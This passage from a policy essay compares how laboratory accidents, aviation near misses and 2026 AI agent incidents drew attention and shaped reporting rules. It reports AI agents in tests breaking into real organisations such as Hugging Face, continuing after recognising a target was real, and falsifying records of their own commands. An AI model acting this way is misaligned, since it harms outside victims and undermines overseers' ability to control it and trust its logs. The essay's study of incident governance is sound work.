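The attack was sudden, since it took place over a few days and OpenAI admitted responsibility on a single day. It was less sudden to people inside the company, which Birkland's definition allows for. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

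How rare the attack was depends on how it is described. AI agents often break the rules of a test, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major developers shortly before the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But as far as the public knew, agents had almost never broken into another company without a human telling them to. A laboratory can likewise describe an accident with an Ebola needle as routine or alarming, and it will usually prefer routine. OpenAI instead called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it added that the attack was a "warning shot" for the world.

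The term "warning shot" also covers the criterion of harm, since a warning shot almost by definition reveals a future harm. Readers need no technical knowledge to see why a program that breaks into one company might break into a bank. The harm so far had fallen on one company, whose name was familiar at least to software developers, while the possible harm extended to everyone who depends on a computer network, which made it harder to picture but gave more people a reason to care.

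Officials and the public learned of OpenAI's role at nearly the same time, because OpenAI had no legal duty to tell any regulator first. California and New York had passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but Booth explains that these apply only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that an earlier version would have covered the attack and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill. Officials and the public also learned of Texas A&M's infections together, but in that case the university had broken a reporting rule.

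### From a security notice to a Senate inquiry

For five days the attack was a computer security story. Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, covered it for a trade publication on July 20 without knowing who was behind it. The victim, the damage and the use of AI were already public when readers learned on July 21 that the attack came from a test by one of the best-known AI companies and that no criminal was involved.

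The political response began then. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on July 23 that a new House bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky AI models. Five days is too short to show that Congress would have ignored an anonymous attack, but the timing suggests that OpenAI's name mattered, much as the CDC's did in 2014.

The companies acted before any government did. OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, tightened its test environments and delayed some training. It also delayed its next product, Astra, partly because of the attack and partly because it was worried about what Astra could do. AFP reported that Astra's release began on September 3. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped its own cybersecurity tests on July 23. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing,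 Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. In late September, OpenAI paused work with its most capable models again after an agent got past another restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. This limited the independence of their review, which could describe how the agents behaved but not when OpenAI had found out.

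That gap became the subject of the Senate inquiry. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on September 9. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, and asked 16 questions to be answered by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests a second reason for the timing, which is that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned over safety that same week.

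Hawley held a hearing on September 30 and used it to promote a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the proposal put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. The day before the hearing, President Trump and several AI companies had signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves.

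State attorneys general used the powers they already had. Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about safety and creating a public nuisance. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the attacks. Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over an apparent intrusion by AI agents into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. She did not name the banks, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

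### Which responses the attack caused

| Response | Date in 2026 | Connection with the attack | Legal effect by December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new controls and training delays | From July | Direct, along with concern about Astra | None, since OpenAI can reverse them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Presented as a response | None, still in committee in late November |
| Senate inquiry | September 9 | Direct | None |
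| White House accord | September 29 | Probably one cause among several | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Confirmed September 30 | Probably began earlier | No formal action by early November |
| California lawsuit | November 16 | Direct, with other incidents | Undecided, but a court could bind OpenAI |

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed its investigation to reporters ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) presented the investigation in the context of growing concern about AI. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that the news came one day after the accord. A reader could easily have mistaken the investigation for a reaction to the summer's events.

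However, Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported for Axios that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the investigation opened "this summer". If both are right, the FTC started in June or July, and the attack cannot have prompted the investigation unless someone had told the agency privately.

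Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), based on Reuters, instead attributes the investigation to incidents reported since July. The accounts are compatible if the FTC began with general worries about chatbots and consumers, and the attack later led it to widen the investigation to agents. Its October 14 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long, covered marketing and privacy as well as safety incidents.

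The proposals in Congress also began before OpenAI's announcement. A House bill, which would make developers report dangerous activity, dates from June 25, nearly four weeks earlier, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight and audits, grew out of a draft its sponsors released in June.

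The AI Kill Switch Act came after the attack but fits it badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a structured test, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. A lawyer might argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, but sponsors writing a bill in response to this attack would be unlikely to leave that question open. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the bill, probably had most of it ready, since two days was very little time to write one. Wisconsin's bill on pathogen research was similarly related to the respirator hose incident.

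The public also had other reasons to worry about AI. Hindustan Times mentions more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in British Columbia in February, and suits by eight states which allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. These cases involve deaths and injuries, though OpenAI's responsibility for them is in dispute. The attack on Hugging Face caused no casualties, but the public already associated OpenAI with casualties when it happened. No laboratory accident in the earlier cases had quite that advantage in drawing attention, though the anthrax letters of 2001 gave the accidents of 2014 a similar one.

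### Attention without a new law

By December 1 the attack had received more political attention in four months than any casualty-free laboratory accident since 2014, but Congress had passed no law because of it. The accord is nonbinding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately, but it is unclear how it would punish one that did not. The measures with legal force, in California and Arizona, rest on laws that existed before the attack. The prosecution in Birmingham after the 1978 outbreak also relied on existing law.

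In September OpenAI urged Congress to set mandatory national requirements, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. On November 30 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated such calls and cited their own pauses, according to Grande (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Such requests are unusual. The oil and nuclear industries were far more defensive after the Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island. A company that has paused has an interest in rules that make its competitors pause too, and a national rule might also replace stricter state ones. Bores's complaint about lobbying suggests that OpenAI's support for regulation depends on the rule.

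If the problem was recognized and solutions were ready, politics was the main obstacle in Congress. Republicans controlled both houses and, apart from Hawley and a few others, put innovation first. The parties also disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws or only set a minimum, a dispute that has little to do with agents. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Democratic senator John Hickenlooper said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

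This changed with the elections of November 3, when Democrats won both houses. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Because the question combined the two issues, some of these voters may have been angry about a nearby data centre without having heard of Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues found it unclear what Congress would do. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window may open when the new members take their seats in January 2027, well within the usual two-year period. If a law follows, it will be hard to separate the influence of the events of July from that of the elections.

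### Failures that came out months later

The disclosures that followed came after longer delays. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

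Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic and a contractor had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the internet although the models had been told they were not. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, harmful code that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers. A third model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That is a fair description of the cause, but it fits the most serious case least well.

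Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had not looked, the public would probably never have known, as with laboratory infections that only a blood test reveals. Anthropic did not name any of the organisations.

In October it disclosed more incidents. A model that should have filled in a practice copy of a government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them. According to Infobae, a model sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Of all these failures, the false report came closest to physical danger, even though it sounds minor next to the attack on Hugging Face, because police may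 respond to a reported homicide with guns drawn.

| Case | Disclosure lag | Who disclosed it | Named victim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 10–13 | 6 days, or 11 until OpenAI's admission | The victim, then OpenAI | Yes | Bills, a Senate inquiry, state investigations and a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic | No | Halted tests, changes at Anthropic and plans for an outside review |
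| Visa applications, May and August | About 5 months for the earliest | Anthropic | Yes, the State Department | Part of the background to the task force's demand for immediate reports |
| False homicide report, July | About 3 months | Anthropic | Yes, the Philadelphia police | Further press coverage during the FTC investigation |

Two other cases had similar lags. Intrusions by Google's Gemini models in May were not publicly confirmed until September. In June, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and this also became public in September. Bonta's complaint refers to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but this may or may not be the Medicare case.

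The lag only partly explains why these failures had smaller consequences than the attack on Hugging Face. They also did less damage, and most became public after people had already heard of a worse one. The delay had the same effect as in Wisconsin and North Carolina, because the agents had stopped long before anyone could ask what they might do next.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8% of runs, and if the runs were independent and alike, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. The two figures are compatible because the institute counted anything a model did without permission in a small set of runs, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations in a very large one. Neither figure is a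 rate for AI agents in general. They are indicators in Kingdon's sense, and would mean little to a reader who had not heard of Hugging Face.

### Whether Hugging Face made older failures newsworthy

The attack brought Anthropic's breaches to light, since Anthropic says the attack prompted its search. Similarly, CDC's 2014 review of the anthrax accident turned up older mistakes. The attack also affected press coverage of the breaches. Fortune (2026) introduced them as the second such disclosure by a major AI company that month, which made the two disclosures look like part of a trend.

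A failure that was public before July is a better test. In April Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher eating lunch in a park found out when an e-mail from the model arrived. The story was vivid and its moral obvious, but it does not seem to have led to a bill or an inquiry. After July 21 it reappeared in Booth's article as evidence that the problem was not unique to OpenAI. METR's list of dozens of incidents had a similar history. The needlestick in Wisconsin had also been public for years before a political change made it useful.

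It is less certain that the attack explains the disclosures of September and October. By then developers were searching their records more carefully, and outside researchers were also looking for incidents. Companies admitted some incidents only after these researchers had found them, according to Hindustan Times. On September 16 OpenAI promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The attack probably contributed to each of these changes, but a company that expects the FTC to ask for its records also has a good reason to disclose incidents first.

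### Whether repetition is making them routine

Reports of such incidents quickly became frequent, which on Birkland's view might have dulled their effect. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. KPBS reports that this was more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. The number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial lapse to the attack itself.

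Bonta used the figure to make the attack look worse, calling it "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI's spokesman used how common the problem was to defend the company, saying that the suit seemed to single it out over something every major AI laboratory had identified. A failure that everyone has is easier to regard as a normal part of the work and harder to blame on anyone. Ebright's weekly count of laboratory exposures can likewise make them seem either more alarming or more normal.

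So far repetition seems to have added to the pressure. The FTC's demands, the lawsuit in California and the investigation in Arizona all came after the public had heard of several incidents, and each cites or covers more than one. However, attention shifted from the agents to the companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm they do. His account fits Anthropic's breaches better than the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their instructions. But it turns a frightening and unfamiliar event into an ordinary question of corporate responsibility, which regulators know how to handle.

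Four months is a short time to judge by. Reports of select agent releases took years to become a routine statistic. AI incidents could become one too if developers begin to publish totals, particularly if none of the incidents injures anyone.

### Where the comparison with laboratories fails

In most laboratory accidents, the only people exposed work for the institution that had the accident, so they seldom have the independence to publicize it. Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, was a separate company with its own security staff and reason to warn its users. It published its account five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet even if it had wanted to. However, outside victims can disclose an intrusion only if they notice it, and two of the victims in Anthropic's case did not.

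Investigators can also reconstruct an agent's actions much better than a laboratory spill. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack and analysed them in hours. Anthropic began its search on a Thursday and had found all three incidents by Friday, but nobody ever settled how smallpox reached Janet Parker. However, METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own commands, though only on a small scale. The company also owns the logs and decides what outsiders may see. Hawley complained that the reviewers could not question the model that had done most of the attacking.

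A third difference is that several developers came forward within weeks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. OpenAI's announcement probably gave other developers a stronger incentive to report than Texas A&M had had. It made reporting less damaging, because the second company to admit a breach attracts less blame than the first, and Anthropic could point out that its models had used an open connection rather than forcing their way out. It also made unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, because victims, journalists and researchers now knew what to look for. In addition, the law keeps select agent reports confidential, but no such law covered these incidents. These conditions may not last, because the lawsuits pending in several states are likely to make reporting more damaging again.

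The risk from AI agents also changes faster than the risk from laboratories. A regulated laboratory that works with the same bacterium for twenty years without an outbreak can learn something from that record. AI developers replace their models within months, and the three Claude models that broke into real systems each responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. A hundred thousand harmless test runs with one model are therefore weak evidence about the next, which may be better at both recognising a real system and breaking into it.

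## Reporting systems that act on near misses without public attention

The near misses described so far mostly led to change when the public heard about them. In American aviation, pilots and controllers report thousands of errors and close calls every month through a system set up only after a crash killed 92 people. Some of these reports lead to corrections that hardly anyone outside the industry notices.

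### The approach to Dulles, 1974

In October 1974 an airline crew flying into Dulles airport, near Washington, received clearance to approach runway 12. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown on the side-view diagram of his chart. That altitude was safe only closer to the airport, because the hills further out rose almost as high. The aircraft landed without incident, and the crew realised their mistake when they reviewed the approach afterwards.

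On December 1 the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet elsewhere on the chart, but he and his colleagues decided that their clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

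The first crew had reported their near miss to their employer, which had recently begun letting pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies the airline as United. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such warnings to other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

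However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, found that United had also taken the warning to the FAA at the Dulles control tower. United's representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport, but Flight 514 received it 44 nautical miles out. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline made no recommendation to the FAA.

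The FAA had received earlier warnings about the same kind of clearance. The Air Force questioned the procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote that the confusion could end in disaster. The FAA promised a study and issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December, but it cancelled the notice less than six months later. The NTSB found that the FAA contributed to the crash by failing to resolve a problem it had known about for years. United's report might have saved Flight 514 if it had reached TWA's pilots, because it described a specific hazard on a specific chart.

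After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also told controllers to include altitude limits in such clearances. In May 1975 it announced a national programme for reporting incidents. Witnesses had told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and the FAA recognised that its role as an enforcer would discourage reports. It therefore asked NASA to receive them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work on April 15, 1976.

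### How the aviation system works

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others may send NASA a report about anything they consider unsafe. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the sender for details. They remove whatever could identify the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name, and eventually destroy the original. If the report reveals a hazard, they alert an organisation that can correct it, such as an airport or the FAA.

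A pilot who reports also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days

This largely removes the incentive to stay silent that Texas A&M had in 2006. A pilot who reports loses little and avoids the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way, so reporting makes sense even when discovery is unlikely.

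NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. One alert from 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met standards but that pilots might have trouble seeing the markings in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway.

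A hard-to-see X could never have become a focusing event, but it could be fixed without one because the repair was cheap and nobody had a reason to oppose it. NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation at critical stages of a flight. It is hard to tell how much they contributed to that rule, since NASA is judging its own programme.

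### What a description adds to a count

The aviation system publishes many of its reports with identifying details removed. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the public database includes the senders' own accounts, though NASA does not verify them. An airline can read how another crew misunderstood a clearance and warn its pilots, whereas a laboratory learns almost nothing it could use from reading that there were 273 releases of select agents in 2024.

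Canada's system for laboratories falls between the two. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, licensed laboratories must notify the Public Health Agency of Canada of incidents that caused or may have caused disease, so a needlestick can count even if the worker stays well. The laboratory then investigates and sends a follow-up report. The agency publishes a yearly analysis that sorts the incidents by what happened and by underlying cause, such as a failure to follow procedures. Other laboratories can see which kinds of failure recur and check their own practice against them, although they cannot read about each accident.

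None of these systems is good at measuring risk. NASA at first received about 400 reports a month and now receives some 25 times as many, yet flying has not become 25 times more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a raw count depends on how often something goes wrong, how much people use the technology and how readily they report failures. California's rules on self-driving cars avoid much of this problem. Companies that test the cars there must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. Abraham and colleagues also studied 75 self-driving incidents collected mainly from press coverage, which were reported after an average delay of 170 days.

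### What AI developers must report

The main laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only after someone has been harmed. The table draws largely on the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | Must a developer report an event without harm? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
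| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Generally no, though a breach of fundamental rights may count | National authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet the Act's separate requirements, including by sending incident reports to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model, even if no one was injured.

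SB 53's clause on deception does not apply to deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. As with the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for testing, it is therefore debatable whether the clause would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

New York's law originally had a different definition, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Their description is hard to reconcile with Alex Bores's claim that this version would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Both can be right if the definition also counted events that only raised the risk of such harm.

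None of these laws requires a developer to announce an incident to the public. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027. If the summary contains little more than totals, Californians will learn about AI incidents much as Americans learn about releases of select agents.

### Whether to wait for harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that some events should trigger a report whether or not harm has followed. A developer may know that somebody has stolen a model but have no way of seeing what the thief does with it. If the duty to report depends on an injury, the developer may never learn that the duty applies. (Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53's clause on stolen models as also covering property damage, while Sidhu and colleagues quote only death and bodily injury.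 The clause requires harm on either reading.)

The International Health Regulations require a country to report any case of smallpox, even if there is only one and the patient recovers. This works well because the list of such diseases is short and a laboratory can confirm a case. A rule for AI developers modeled on this one would need an equally clear test for "loss of control", and no such test is generally accepted.

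Others want developers to report every incident and near miss. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the main argument for wide reporting is that it could reveal dangers that look trivial one at a time, and the main argument against it is that it could overwhelm the officials who have to read the reports. An agency can handle a large volume, as NASA does with more than 10,000 aviation reports a month, but NASA has experienced staff and decades of practice.

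### Counting small events together

A rule that assesses each event separately can miss a serious problem made up of small ones. Suppose that a certain fault has a 1% chance of causing serious harm each time it occurs, and that a regulator must step in when the chance exceeds 10% (both numbers are invented). No single occurrence reaches the threshold, but the chance that at least one of 20 occurrences causes serious harm is

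1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI and tested their rules on ten cases. One was the use of the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image ranked as moderate harm, and only the total justified escalation. Five cases led to escalation, two to a lesser alert and three to no action.

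The result for Grok is less clear than it looks. Escalation required harm at level 4 out of 5, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the case did not reach that level in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so escalating it must have relied partly on judgement. They also tested their own rules on cases they had chosen, so the exercise shows that grouping can work but not how often it would raise false alarms.

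How well a rule for grouping incidents works depends on which ones it counts together and over what period. A three-year period would not have connected the live anthrax that a CDC laboratory sent out in 2006 with its similar mistake in 2014. If the groups were very broad, such as all needlesticks, the total would exceed any low threshold every year, and officials would probably learn to ignore it.

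Grouping small reports also requires somebody to receive them. The laws in California and New York do not require developers to report most harmless events, so a regulator would have few reports to group. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them.

### Reports that nobody has to act on

NASA can send alerts but cannot order anyone to follow them. In January 2025 an airliner approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing 67 people. Good Morning America found at least four earlier reports in NASA's system about incidents linked to that runway. FlightGlobal describes a near-collision in Washington that a passenger jet's pilot reported to NASA, in which the jet and a helicopter came within 0.18 nautical miles (about 330 metres) of each other at the same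 height.

Four reports among more than two million are easier to pick out after a crash than before one, but a rule for grouping incidents would at least have given somebody a reason to read them together. The FAA has had broader trouble with this kind of analysis. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* quotes a government inspector general who found that the agency had no integrated approach to its data on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission.

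Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would give an agency the power that NASA lacks. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would have to argue that it did not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened this argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. The agency could then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. But the proposal covers only systems already available to the public, so it would have missed an attack by models still under test. A developer could also reduce what it had to report by making vaguer claims in its original argument.

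Regulators may not always need new powers to act on incident reports. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems these reports reveal, and that reviewing their powers would show where the gaps are.

But an agency with the power to act may not use it. The FAA could have changed its procedures at any time after TWA's letter in 1970, but did so only after the crash. Confidential reporting seems to work best for problems that one organisation can fix cheaply, like the taxiway marking in Los Angeles. When a remedy is expensive or inconvenient to somebody powerful, officials may also need public pressure to act, and confidential reports create little of it.

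### Protecting the reporter without hiding the event

Aviation reduces this conflict by publishing much of what happened but not the name of the person who reported it, so journalists could look up earlier incidents at Reagan National after the collision. The law on select agents keeps both the name and the report confidential.

The aviation approach would be harder to copy in a field with few organisations, because a detailed account might identify its source even without a name. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, so a reader cannot easily guess which one misread a chart. But few American organisations work at biosafety level 4, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Removing enough detail to hide the source could also remove what made the account useful.

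Immunity in aviation reporting protects individuals, while the AI laws require companies to report. A regulator could protect an employee who reports an incident and still publish the company's name. The public would learn more, but the company would have a stronger reason to discourage staff from reporting.

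## What separates the cases that drew attention from those that did not

Aviation has a system that can correct small hazards without publicity. Few laboratories or AI developers have a comparable one, so for them it matters more which accidents the public hears about. The table gives each case's scores on Birkland's five criteria, its disclosure lag and the response to it. The three 2026 cases and the Utah exposure, which became public in 2026, have entries marked "incomplete" because their two-year periods are still running.

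| Case | Sudden? | Rare? | Harm done or revealed | Concentrated? | Officials and public learned together? | Disclosure lag | Response within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham smallpox, 1966 | No | No | About 70 ill | Partly | Yes, of the outbreak | 10 weeks, or about 12 years for the laboratory link | A private inspection |
| London smallpox, 1973 | Yes | Yes | 2 deaths | Yes | Probably | About 3 weeks | Inquiry, voluntary code |
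| Birmingham smallpox, 1978 | Yes | Yes | 1 death | Yes | Yes | About a month | Inquiry, prosecution, promise of legal controls |
| CDC anthrax shipments, 2006 | Yes | Unclear | Future harm | Yes | No | 8 years | Internal checks |
| Texas A&M infections, 2006 | Only the disclosure | Unclear | 1 illness | Yes | Nearly | 14 months | Suspension, House hearing |
| Wisconsin spill and needlestick, 2013 | Yes | Disputed | Future harm, disputed | Yes | No | 18 months (needlestick), 7 to 8 years (spill) | Pressure from NIH, new university rules |
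| CDC anthrax, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Future harm | Yes | Nearly | 2 weeks | House hearing, halted shipments, part in the funding pause |
| Smallpox vials, 2014 | Only the discovery | Yes | Future harm | Partly | Nearly | Decades | Searches of storage rooms, otherwise as above |
| CDC bird flu, 2014 | Partly | Unclear | Future harm | Partly | Nearly, though some staff knew for weeks | About 6 months | As for CDC anthrax |
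| Dugway anthrax, 2015 | Only the discovery | Unclear | Future harm | No | Nearly | Up to 11 years | House hearing, military reforms, stricter inactivation rule |
| UNC coronaviruses, 2015–2020 | Yes | Disputed | Future harm, hard to judge | Yes | No | 118 days to 5 years | None known |
| Wisconsin respirator hose, 2019 | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No | 3 years 4 months | None, but a state bill after disclosure |
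| A typical select agent release, 2024 | Yes | No | No illness | Yes, but unnamed | No | Up to 20 months, within a total | None known |
| Utah classroom, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Future harm | Yes, but unnamed | No | About 7 months | Incomplete: new stockroom procedures |
| Irkutsk death, 2026 | Yes | Yes | 1 death, cause unknown | Yes | Yes | None from the death | Incomplete: quarantines, WHO inquiries |
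| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Damage to one company, future harm | Yes | Nearly | 6 days, or 11 for OpenAI's role | Incomplete: bills, Senate hearing, state lawsuit |
| Anthropic's breaches, 2026 | Partly | Unclear | Future harm | Yes, but unnamed | Yes | 3 to 4 months | Incomplete: changes at Anthropic |

Nine of the seventeen cases led to a legislative hearing, a publicly announced inquiry or a bill within two years. In all nine, officials and the public learned of the event at about the same time. In six of the other eight, officials knew well before the public did. The exceptions are the 1966 outbreak and Anthropic's breaches. No other criterion separates the two groups as well. Suddenness is a weaker guide, since most of the accidents that led to none of these responses were also sudden.

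The pattern is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The three accidents of 2014 prompted a single response, so they hardly count as separate cases. The scores, especially for rarity, also involve judgement.

### Harm, luck and resilience

The accidents of 2014 are the best evidence against the idea that accidents get little attention because nobody is hurt. Nobody fell ill, yet Congress held a hearing within a month. The idea best fits the Utah exposure, which hurt nobody and got little attention.

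Visible harm does not guarantee a response either, as the smallpox outbreak of 1966 showed. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in 2024, yet it did not change Americans' views on climate change or their intention to vote for stricter climate policies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026). In a theoretical model from *Defocusing disasters?*, by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, a worse disaster makes the danger more vivid but can still make preventive policy less likely, because it also destroys wealth and strains budgets. This effect matters less for laboratory accidents, which seldom cost governments much.

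Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people judge a danger that came to nothing. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

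In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a riskier and a safer course of action. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier course.

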